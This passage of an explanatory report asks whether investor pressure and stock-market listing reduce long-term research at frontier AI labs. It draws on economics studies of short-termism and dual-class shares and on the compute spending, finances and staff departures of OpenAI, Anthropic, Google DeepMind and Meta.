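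*Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* (Gao, Hsu and Li, 2018) compares the patents of listed and private companies from 1997 to 2008. Listed companies relied more on existing knowledge and were less likely to enter new fields of technology than private companies. The paper considers several explanations, including the companies' age, their chief executives' appetite for risk and their takeover policies, and concludes that the shorter horizon of stock-market investors is a key one.

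A stock-market listing may increase a company's research budget but make it more cautious about which projects it chooses. This fits the idea that publishing accounts helps protect the size of a research budget more than it helps protect the riskiest projects within it.

### Slow trials for cancer drugs

Drug companies have a similar choice between quick and slow projects. A trial in patients with late-stage cancer can show fairly soon whether a drug extends their lives, while a trial of early-stage treatment or prevention takes much longer. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams found that private research favours the quick trials more than it should, and that the years of life lost as a result appear to be worth a great deal.

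They identify two possible causes, short-termism and the fixed length of patents. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the date of application, and drug companies normally apply before their trials begin. Suppose two drugs would each earn $1 billion a year until their patents expired, but one needs three years of trials and the other twelve:

| | Three-year trial | Twelve-year trial |
|---|---|---|
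| Total earnings under patent | $17 billion | $8 billion |
| Value today at a 10% required return | $6.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| The same, if both drugs got 17 years of protected sales | $6.0 billion | $2.6 billion |

Even a company that didn't mind waiting would prefer the three-year trial, because the slower drug would have nine fewer years of patent-protected sales. Extending the patent to make up for those years would help, but a company that requires a 10% annual return would still value the slow drug at less than half as much as the quick one. Governments could reduce the bias by changing patent terms or subsidising slow research.

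Regulators could also accept earlier signs that a drug works. In leukaemia, for example, they have long accepted measurements of blood cells as evidence, so companies don't always have to wait to see how long patients live. Budish and colleagues found that slow diseases were less neglected where such measures were available. This supports the argument that evidence of progress during a project can rescue it.

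The study doesn't compare listed drug companies with private ones, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from shareholders. The American Economic Association's summary, *Long clinical trials may skew the research agenda for drug companies*, attributes the problem to both short-term corporate thinking and limited patents. AI labs depend much less on patents, but they may also lose part of the reward for slow research if rivals catch up or copy the work before the labs can earn much from it.

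### Shareholders who protect managers

Pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions own most of the shares in large American companies. If they made managers short-sighted, companies in which they held more shares should innovate less. Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, found the opposite. (Zingales is the economist who later helped coin "amoral drift".)

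Institutional ownership was associated with a larger increase in innovation in highly competitive industries than in less competitive ones. This is evidence against the explanation that institutional investors make lazy managers work harder. If that were the reason, they should matter least in highly competitive industries, where managers already have to work hard to survive.

Aghion and colleagues prefer a different explanation. Managers may avoid risky research because they could lose their jobs if it fails. An institution that follows the company closely can tell bad luck from bad management, so managers have less to fear. Companies with more institutional owners were indeed less likely to fire their chief executives when profits fell.

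Institutions may also simply prefer to buy shares in innovative companies. The economists tried to rule this out with the same general method that Bernstein applied to the Nasdaq, and still thought institutional owners affected innovation. If they are right, it matters whether a lab's shareholders understand AI research well enough to excuse an honest failure. Amazon and Google, as shareholders in Anthropic, probably do, but they also have interests as its suppliers.

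### Looking for damage in the whole economy

Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, notes that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for at least forty years. If stock markets had made companies neglect research and other long-term investment for that long, the companies should have become less profitable by now, but he finds no such decline.

This is a good reply to people who think short-termism ruins companies, but a weaker one to people who worry about research that mainly benefits people outside the company, because a company can drop that research without hurting its profits.

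Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* (2021) that if stock markets were to blame for falling American investment, it should have fallen faster than in Europe and Japan, where large companies depend less on stock markets. He finds that the evidence doesn't fit that explanation. In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact* (2022), he adds that corporate research spending has grown faster than the economy.

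Roe (2022), in *Stock Market Short-Termism*, also warns that short-termism can affect some companies without having a large effect on the economy. For example, if a listed company drops a promising drug so that its chief executive can sell shares at a higher price, a private company may buy the drug and finish the trials. Patients would then still get the drug, even though the listed company's decision would count as a cut in investment in the study of vesting stock.

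Companies that just meet their earnings targets reduce their investment in research, and chief executives whose companies miss lose about 7% of their pay, according to Bunker (2016), in *The potential costs of “short-termism” to U.S. economic growth*. In a model the economist Stephen Terry used to estimate the total effect, the pressure to meet targets slows economic growth by almost 0.1 percentage points a year, which would leave the economy about 3% smaller after thirty years.

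According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the model, the pressure lowers growth by leaving research money at the wrong companies. This could happen even while total research spending rises, so Terry and Roe could both be right. Bunker finds the evidence of short-termism at individual companies more convincing than the estimate for the whole economy.

### Bell Labs and the retreat from science

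Total research spending can also rise while companies do less basic science, because "research and development" includes turning existing knowledge into products. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that scientists at large companies in a range of industries published less over time between 1980 and 2006. The value attributable to companies' scientific research also fell, while the value of their technical knowledge, as measured by patents, held steady.

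The paper finds that growing secrecy among companies is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop in publications. An earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), links companies' retreat from science to globalisation and to their concentrating on fewer lines of business. A company that sells only one kind of product is less likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery, so leaving science to universities may be sensible even if its shareholders are patient.

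Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of what was lost. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his theory of information there a year later. AT&T had a monopoly on most American telephone service, and regulators let it charge prices that covered its costs and a reasonable profit. Its customers therefore paid for much of the research and had no rival to switch to.

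AT&T was a listed company throughout this period. By the 1950s it had more than a million shareholders, and no founder controlled it. Its shareholders accepted decades of basic research, probably because the monopoly could pay for it and still give them a steady dividend. This suggests a listed company can fund research for decades if it doesn't have to worry about competitors.

AT&T's monopoly ended in 1984, when the company gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government lawsuit. Bell Labs survived under a series of owners that faced much more competition, and in 2008 one of them, Alcatel-Lucent, largely ended the lab's basic research in physics. Few people would want to bring back the old arrangement. Customers had paid for the research through their telephone bills, and the public got many of the benefits only because the government in 1956 made AT&T license its patents to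 other companies.

### How much of this applies to AI labs

Most of the data in these studies stop before 2012, and the typical company in them was tiny compared with a frontier lab. The comparisons between listed and private companies are particularly hard to apply to these labs. Asker and colleagues assumed that private companies face less pressure because a few people own them, but OpenAI, which is also private, raised money from outside investors twice in 2026, and its employees were already selling shares in 2024. Delaying its listing until 2027 may therefore protect its research less than these studies suggest.

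Bernstein's results on inventors seem more likely to apply to AI labs. Many researchers at Anthropic own shares that they can sell now or soon, and they no longer need another discovery to become rich. But OpenAI's share sales show that some of this selling can happen before an IPO. Bernstein followed companies for five years, so a comparable test of Anthropic's listing would not be possible until late 2031. It would also need a better measure than patents, because labs keep many of their best ideas secret.

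Larger projects will face more pressure from quarterly targets. At the IPO price, Anthropic had roughly 18 billion shares, so an extra $180 million of spending in a quarter would lower earnings by about one cent a share. A small team with an odd idea could work for years without shareholders noticing. A project that spent $10 billion on compute in a single quarter would lower earnings by more than fifty cents a share, and its managers would have to explain why.

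Those large projects are also the hardest for other companies to rescue. Many companies can afford to take over an abandoned drug, but only a handful could take over an AI project on that scale. Smaller ideas have a better chance of surviving, since a researcher can leave to start a company, and a listed lab may later buy it, as the companies Bernstein studied did.

Investors who want AGI are unlikely to object to research in general, and the tax data give little reason to expect a listed lab to do less of it. The patent studies suggest that the lab will do more of what it already knows how to do, which for an AI lab mostly means scaling.

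## What the labs do with their money, compute and researchers

No frontier lab publishes how much it spends on long-term research. The evidence is indirect and comes from the labs' financial accounts, outside estimates of how they use compute, and what researchers say when they quit.

### Research, training and customers

The best-known estimate of how a lab divides its compute comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and roughly another $2 billion on compute for serving customers. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to final training runs, which produce the versions a lab releases. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports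 of OpenAI's total compute bill and its own estimates of what it cost to train each model OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025.

The $4.5 billion is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on long-horizon research that year. The true figure could be far lower, because the estimate also includes short-term research, such as a two-week test of a change to next spring's model.

Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. It also says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a total of about $17 billion for 2025. If these figures are right, research and development fell from about 70% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 to a little over half in 2025, even though spending on it almost doubled. OpenAI's researchers could have had many more chips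 than before while a larger share of its compute went to customers. The figures come from separate estimates, so the real fall may have been smaller.

OpenAI also used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks a bigger run would have taken longer and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure. Competition seems to have shortened the project, though probably only by months.

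Anthropic reports nearly all its compute spending under one heading. According to Parekh, it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter amount was 58 cents, according to figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

Outside estimates of the cost of serving customers allow a rough split of Anthropic's compute spending. R&D World reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models at over 70% in May, and later at over 85% for one model. Serving customers might therefore cost between 15 and 30 cents per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's compute cost at $5.6 billion in the second quarter. On these assumptions, between $2.1 billion and $3.9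 billion of that, or 38% to 69%, was left for research and training. The range is too wide to show a trend, but it suggests that serving customers hasn't displaced research at Anthropic.

Both companies have planned for much higher training costs. Galileo Research (2026), citing confidential forecasts leaked to the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI expected its training costs to reach $121 billion in 2028, while Anthropic's would peak at about $30 billion. The forecasts predate May 2026, and Anthropic has since signed very large compute contracts.

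### Anthropic's profit and its $104 billion loss

Anthropic has reported a profit, a small loss and an enormous loss for overlapping periods of 2026, and all of them are correct. Its results for the first nine months of the year, as given by Sacra, depend on what they count:

| Measure | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $6.6 billion gain | Cash coming in and going out as the business runs |
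| Operating result | $1.26 billion loss | Also costs that use no cash, such as paying staff in stock |
| Net result | $104 billion loss | Also $94.3 billion for the rising value of notes and similar instruments |

The $94.3 billion comes mostly from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion and can take a fixed number of shares instead of repayment. If those shares rise in value to $3 billion, the lab has to record a $2 billion loss, although it hasn't paid anybody. Anthropic lost $104 billion on paper mainly because its valuation rose, and the loss took no money away from research.

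Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In an explanation quoted by Rijo, it blamed this mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donations and stock pay, Anthropic made an "adjusted" operating profit of $2.46 billion, or 15% of revenue.

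OpenAI's adjusted figures were much worse. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, adds that the $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay. With stock pay included, the operating loss was about $13.5 billion, though OpenAI may have used more or less cash than that.

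OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its adjusted costs, while Anthropic's revenue exceeded its adjusted costs. The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If needing investors' money limits long-term research, the effect should be stronger at OpenAI.

### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

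Published totals of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they count different contracts:

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | S-1 of 26 October | Future leases |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, from the same S-1 | Those leases, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| About $800 billion | Parekh and Mowshowitz, from the same S-1 | Leases and purchase contracts, added up by partner |
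| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Anthropic's own total, including contracts signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same total, updated |

Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes it as future leases, which is more likely because the sum covers several providers and terms of one to 20 years.

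Anthropic does not have to pay any of these totals in full soon, and may never have to. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from contracts that Anthropic or its partners can end, or that depend on conditions that have not been met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But the total excludes contracts with no fixed price, which could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

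For a research director, when Anthropic's compute commitments fall due matters more than their $900.9 billion total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and $451.6 billion is due before 2031. The $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Before its IPO, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a third of what it has to pay before 2031. It can afford slow research for now, but it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly.

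Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If the company orders too little, it loses customers to rivals, and if it orders too much, it could be unable to pay. He said it therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects. The $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter is the sort of cost a company incurs when it plans this cautiously and demand turns out higher.

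Some of Anthropic's chip contracts are "take-or-pay", which means it pays for the chips whether it uses them or not. This could protect long-term research when demand is weak. If customers don't need the chips, giving them to researchers costs almost nothing extra, unless Anthropic can rent them to somebody else. Long-term research may be in more danger when demand is strong, because customers would pay for every chip the researchers use.

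Two of Anthropic's chip suppliers, Broadcom and Google, have agreed to absorb part of the losses if it stops paying for certain chips, which makes lenders willing to accept a lower return, as Epoch AI explains. The suppliers profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips, and it matters little to them whether the chips serve customers or run strange experiments. But they need Anthropic to stay able to pay, so they have a reason to prefer work that brings in revenue.

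### ChatGPT and the researchers who left

In December 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo calling for improvements to ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 model had just won a lot of praise, and Anthropic was growing quickly among business customers. According to TechBriefly (2026), OpenAI wound down several projects unrelated to language models during a wider reorganisation, and the teams behind its image and video generators, DALL-E and Sora, were short of resources.

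Business Today's *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (2026) reports that Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI, resigned in January. He had led the team behind o1 and o3, the models with which OpenAI learned to get better answers through longer reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* quotes his farewell message, in which he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He later said on a podcast that he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he thought was no longer possible at a company that puts measures such as user growth first. The Decoder reports that he sees continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, as the main route to AGI.

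In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a person familiar with OpenAI's research says the company now treats language models as "an engineering problem" and gets big gains from adding compute, algorithms and data. The person says original blue-sky research there is "quite tough", especially for people outside the central teams. A senior employee said they had always felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets", according to The American Bazaar.

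Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic the same month. OpenAI had given her what The American Bazaar calls an "impossible" task, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Her case is better evidence of conflict between safety and a popular product than of conflict between slow and quick research.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, rejected the criticism, saying foundational research "remains central" and still gets most of the company's compute. He also told the Financial Times that putting research into products improves the science because feedback arrives sooner, and that OpenAI was working towards an "automated scientist".

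Chen's claim about compute fits Epoch AI's estimates, at least up to 2025. But he didn't define "foundational", and most of OpenAI's compute could go to research even if nearly all of that research were meant to improve language models within a year. Feedback from products, such as customer complaints, is little help to research that is years from a product.

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that OpenAI began showing adverts in February 2026, after Altman had called adverts in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort". By August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September. The adverts are often cited as evidence that OpenAI has put business before research, but selling them takes few research chips, and the money could even help pay for slow projects. The greater risk is that adverts give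 a company a reason to care about how many hours people spend with its product, and this can affect which research looks useful.

Business customers probably have more effect on the research agenda. They brought in over half of OpenAI's revenue by the autumn, and they mainly want more reliable AI agents. OpenAI wants much the same for its automated scientist, so commercial pressure could speed up that long-term project while depriving others of resources.

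### What Google DeepMind keeps to itself

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers had to pass a stricter review, and generative AI papers that the company considered strategic had to wait six months.

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and Google learned that publishing research could help its competitors. DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3 than with AlphaFold 2. It described the new system in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. It released the code six months later, after many scientists had protested, and only for non-commercial use. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, uses the technology to design drugs.

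These limits could help protect long-term research at Google because, as Bryan and Lemus argued, a company keeps more of the value of its work when rivals struggle to copy it. But they hurt people outside Google, as well as Google researchers whose careers depend on publishing. Some of those researchers will leave, and those most attached to open science may also be the most interested in basic questions.

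It's hard to blame impatient shareholders for any of this, because DeepMind's parent company is rich and its founders' votes limit other shareholders' influence. The restrictions are better evidence for the fourth view, that labs respond mainly to their rivals. They also make research priorities harder to study. If DeepMind publishes fewer papers on fundamental questions, outsiders can't tell whether it's doing less of that research or keeping more of it secret.

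### Start-ups founded on long bets

Researchers who can't pursue an idea at a large lab can try to raise money for it themselves, and several well-known ones have. Four start-ups raised about $7 billion between them:

| Start-up | Money raised | What it offered investors | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion by April 2025 | A safe superintelligence, with nothing to sell before it | None by the end of 2025 |
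| AMI Labs | About $1 billion in early 2026 | AI that understands the physical world, after years of research | None at the time of its funding |
| Ineffable Intelligence | About $1 billion in 2026 | AI that learns from its own experience | None at the time of its funding |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion in July 2025 | AI that people can easily adapt and work with, and a product within months | Tinker, since October 2025 |

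Safe Superintelligence made the strictest version of the promise, to release nothing before superintelligence, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that it might release something earlier. He said this could be either because superintelligence could take a long time or because the public should see powerful AI before superintelligence arrives. Neither reason has much to do with investors. Another co-founder, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta that summer.

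Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta. He has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they learn too little from text about how the world behaves. AMI Labs builds "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a physical situation. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned at the outset that the company wouldn't have a product in three months. It planned early trials with partners, though, starting with Nabla, a medical software company that LeBrun co-founded.

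David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Silver wants AI to learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero did when it mastered Go without studying human games. He thinks AI that learns mainly from human text will struggle to go far beyond what people already know.

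Thinking Machines fits least well on this list because it never really abandoned a long-term bet. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, promised a product from the start, and the company released Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models, eight months after announcing itself. Even so, Andrew Tulloch left for Meta, and several other staff members, including co-founders, went to OpenAI in January 2026.

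Access to compute may have been one reason, according to Fortune (2026). Established labs complain that they don't have enough compute for blue-sky research, new models and customers all at once. A start-up without customers can give nearly all its chips to research, but it may struggle to get enough of them, because chip makers serve their biggest buyers first. All the money Safe Superintelligence had raised would cover about four months of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at its 2025 rate.

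Having less compute matters less if the idea being tested doesn't need much. Ilya Sutskever has said that large labs use so much of their compute to serve customers that his company, Safe Superintelligence, is at less of a disadvantage in research than it appears. He may be right about early experiments, but a method that works on a small scale eventually has to be tested on a large one. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence will probably have to raise more money at that point, and will then have to show investors some progress.

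### Crowded out or unpromising

A lab that drops a slow project may be giving in to investors, or it may have decided that the idea was bad. The best way to tell would be from the lab's own records, provided its scientists had estimated each project's chance of success, value and duration before each decision. If slow projects lost their compute more often than quick ones with the same expected value, after a reasonable discount for waiting, the lab was basing its decisions on something other than scientific promise. No lab has published such records, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

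Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving, sources say* summarises a WIRED report that Tworek left after OpenAI sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over research direction. This sounds more like a scientific disagreement than an order from the finance department. But a chief scientist who knows the company needs another $30 billion from investors may start to prefer ideas that work soon, even if nobody tells him to.

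Sora and DALL-E were reportedly short of resources too, even though they were already products with millions of users. That would be hard to explain if investors were pushing OpenAI from research towards products. OpenAI seems to have been concentrating on language models, at the expense of both slow research and less important products.

The timing suggests that OpenAI's code red memo was a response to competition, since it followed a rival's successful release. No failed experiment or shareholder complaint is known to have prompted it. Investors may still have influenced it indirectly, because they were valuing the company at $500 billion and expected revenue to match.

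OpenAI's compute budget triples in 2026, which offers another test of whether an idea lost out only because chips were scarce. If so, the company should return to it. If it doesn't, its leaders probably think the idea won't work, or serving customers has used up the new chips too.

Researchers can also seek money outside the large labs. Within weeks of Tworek's departure, The Information reported that he was looking for up to $1 billion to start his own lab. LeCun and Silver each raised about that much for ideas that large labs weren't fully committed to. Their fundraising makes it harder to argue that investors as a group refuse to fund slow research, though it doesn't prove the ideas are good, because investors may be paying for famous names.

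Some investors back both kinds of company. Sequoia, a venture firm, helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 and has also invested in Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence. An investor with shares in several labs doesn't need each of them to try everything, so it can want Anthropic to concentrate on Claude while it pays another company to look for a replacement. A researcher at a large lab would see this as investors crowding out long-term research, even though the investors were still paying for it elsewhere.

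## Whether founder control protects long-term research

A founder with most of the votes can keep a slow project going at a large company, even if investors would rather pay a start-up to try it. Studies of dual-class companies suggest that this power helps research, although the benefit to shareholders tends to fade as a company ages. But founders of the big AI developers have cut slow research themselves, apparently because a rival had pulled ahead.

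### Votes, ownership and waste

Early studies suggested that founder control hurt outside shareholders. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, found that American dual-class companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the stock, and less when insiders held more of the votes. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that as the gap between insiders' votes and ownership widened, chief executives earned more, companies made worse acquisitions, and cash and new investment added less to the value of outsiders' shares.

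*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a survey of this research by Adams and Ferreira (2026), says the votes may not be to blame. When Gompers and colleagues tried to adjust for companies choosing their own share structure, the evidence against votes mostly disappeared, but the evidence in favour of ownership mostly remained. The gap that Masulis and colleagues measured also widens when insiders sell stock, even if their votes stay the same.

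A founder's remaining stake may therefore matter more than their votes. Elon Musk has over 80% of SpaceX's votes and a claim on about 42% of its profits, so he bears about 42 cents of every dollar the company wastes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 but only about 13% of its shares, so he bore about 13 cents.

The ages of the company and its founder matter too. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, found that dual-class companies start out more valuable than single-class ones and lose this advantage over time. In the matched comparison that Adams and Ferreira describe, dual-class companies were worth about 14% more relative to their assets at the end of their IPO year. The advantage lasted about six years and then became a discount. Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early advantage, and the later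 discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between votes and ownership had grown.

This pattern supports sunset clauses, which end the extra votes after a fixed period. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, propose a period such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller vote to extend it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) replies that a founder's vision can come at any time, as when Steve Jobs invented the iPhone long after Apple's IPO. Apple is an awkward example because it had no dual-class shares, and its board pushed Jobs out in 1985 and brought him back in 1997.

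Google is a better example. It went public in August 2004 and bought DeepMind in January 2014. A ten-year sunset on its founders' extra voting rights would have ended their control about seven months after the purchase, before DeepMind had started work on AlphaFold.

### More patents, but perhaps not for long

*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019, revised August 2026) gives the best argument that extra votes for founders help research. In the paper's model, a founder can put years of effort into something that is valuable only inside the company. Once the work is done, shareholders could dismiss the founder and keep the results. A founder who expects this will put in less effort. Extra votes solve this by making the founder impossible to remove, but they also let the founder take more from the company as it ages.

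Kim and colleagues followed American companies that changed their share structure between 1971 and 2022. They compared 186 companies that adopted dual-class shares with others that kept one vote per share. The value of the companies that adopted them rose relative to their assets, stayed higher for about five years, and returned to normal within ten, but citations to their patents kept increasing. The 224 companies that gave up dual-class shares showed roughly the opposite pattern.

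Both groups had followed similar trends before the switch, so companies probably didn't adopt dual-class shares because their research was already improving. A founder might still have asked for more votes because they privately expected a breakthrough. Most of the increase came from companies that had not produced cited patents before, so the result applies less to a lab that is already inventive. Like the patent measure in Bernstein's draft, this one counts citations over only about three years, so it is weak evidence about ten-year research projects.

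Other studies agree that dual-class companies innovate more, but they disagree about when. *The innovation effect of dual-class shares* (Cao, Leng and colleagues, 2020) found the effect in high-tech sectors, in industries where innovation is hard, and at companies that depend heavily on selling stock. *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (2018), a summary by Baran, Forst and Via of their own study on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports more and better patents only at companies that were short of money, and only for about five years after the IPO.

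Extra votes let a founder sell stock to pay for research without handing control to the buyers. If this is the main way founder control protects research, it should help more at SpaceX, which needs outside investors, than at Alphabet or Meta, which have large profits.

*Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2021) found that banning dual-class shares lowered companies' research output, value and profitability in the long run. This is useful evidence because a ban doesn't depend on what any one founder wants, although places and times with bans may also differ in other ways.

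Sunset clauses could also lead founders to put in less effort, even before they lose control. Kim and colleagues found that ending dual-class shares had no discernible effect on a company's value if it had a sunset clause, but initially lowered the value if it didn't. They suggest that founders who expected to lose control had been working less hard all along.

### A 19-point lead after three years

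Dual-class shares were unusual among American technology IPOs until recently. The finance professor Jay Ritter's figures put the proportion below 10% in most years before 2012, compared with almost half in 2025. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, also compares the shares of newly listed companies with those of established companies of similar size and relative price. These are the average differences in return over three years, for IPOs from 1980 to 2024:

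| | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 18.6 points better | 2.4 points worse |
| Other companies | 12.1 points worse | 13.8 points worse |

The 19-point lead doesn't show that extra votes made these companies do better. Founders can demand more votes when investors are competing to buy, so the most promising companies may get both dual-class shares and high returns. Outside technology, dual-class companies did only slightly better than single-class ones. Supporters of founder control could answer that votes matter most in companies where the founder's vision matters most, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

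A few big winners could also account for the result. Ritter's average covers 309 dual-class technology companies. If ten of them had beaten similar companies by 600 points each and the rest had only kept pace, the average lead would still be 19 points.

Returns are also a poor measure of the value of a share structure that buyers already know about. If investors had understood on the first day how much founder control was worth, they would have paid for it then, and their later returns would have been ordinary. Many of the companies didn't have a controlling founder anyway. In a sample of IPOs from 1988 to 2017 that Adams and Ferreira describe, only about a third of dual-class companies had a founder as chief executive or chair.

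### DeepMind inside Alphabet

DeepMind is the usual example of research that a founder-controlled company protected. Larry Page was Google's chief executive when it bought the lab, and he and Sergey Brin have kept just over half of the shareholder votes. But DeepMind's loss in 2019 was less than 2% of Alphabet's profit, so ordinary shareholders might have tolerated it too. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020 only because other Alphabet companies paid it £826 million, about three times as much as the year before.

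DeepMind's leaders wanted more protection than a friendly owner could give. For years they sought a separate legal structure, of a kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. The votes of Alphabet's founders could protect DeepMind from the company's other shareholders, but not from Alphabet itself.

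In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. The merged lab had to build Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT, so a larger share of its researchers now worked on one urgent product. The lab still did long-term research, and released AlphaFold 3 a year later. But Google co-founder Sergey Brin returned to work on Gemini, and in a February 2025 memo to staff, reported by the New York Times, he recommended working 60 hours a week because "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot".

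Investors can influence a company even when they can't outvote its founders. In November 2022 the hedge fund TCI publicly urged Alphabet to cut staff and reduce its losses on Waymo, its self-driving car company. Two months later Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs, and DeepMind closed its office in Edmonton, Canada, where Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had worked. Alphabet's managers may have wanted the cuts anyway, and they kept funding Waymo.

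### Meta's headsets and its research lab

Meta is a clearer case of a founder, Mark Zuckerberg, using his votes to keep a long-term project going. Its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, lost about $64 billion from 2020 to 2024. In 2022 alone it lost $13.7 billion, almost a third of the operating profit Meta would otherwise have made, and Meta's shares fell by nearly two thirds. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter owned Meta stock, asked the company in an open letter to limit this spending to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs across the company, but Reality Labs lost even more money in each of the next two years.

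A board that shareholders could replace would probably have given in to investor pressure. It's harder to say whether that would have been a mistake. Meta's smart glasses sold better than expected, but virtual reality remained a small market, and in January 2026 the company cut about a tenth of the jobs in its Reality Labs division.

Kim and colleagues found that when sales are weak, older dual-class companies adjust their investment less to new opportunities than similar single-class companies do. The researchers take this as a sign that founders protect what they have built at shareholders' expense. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a founder is being stubborn or patient until the project succeeds or fails.

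Zuckerberg was less patient with Meta's basic AI research, which cost far less. In 2013 he recruited Yann LeCun to set up FAIR, a lab that published its work openly and created PyTorch, a programming tool that AI researchers use worldwide. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta formed a separate group to build generative AI products, and FAIR became less important to the company. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, left in 2025.

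That April, Meta released Llama 4, a language model that disappointed many developers. Zuckerberg then spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR. The next month LeCun announced that he was leaving to found what became AMI Labs.

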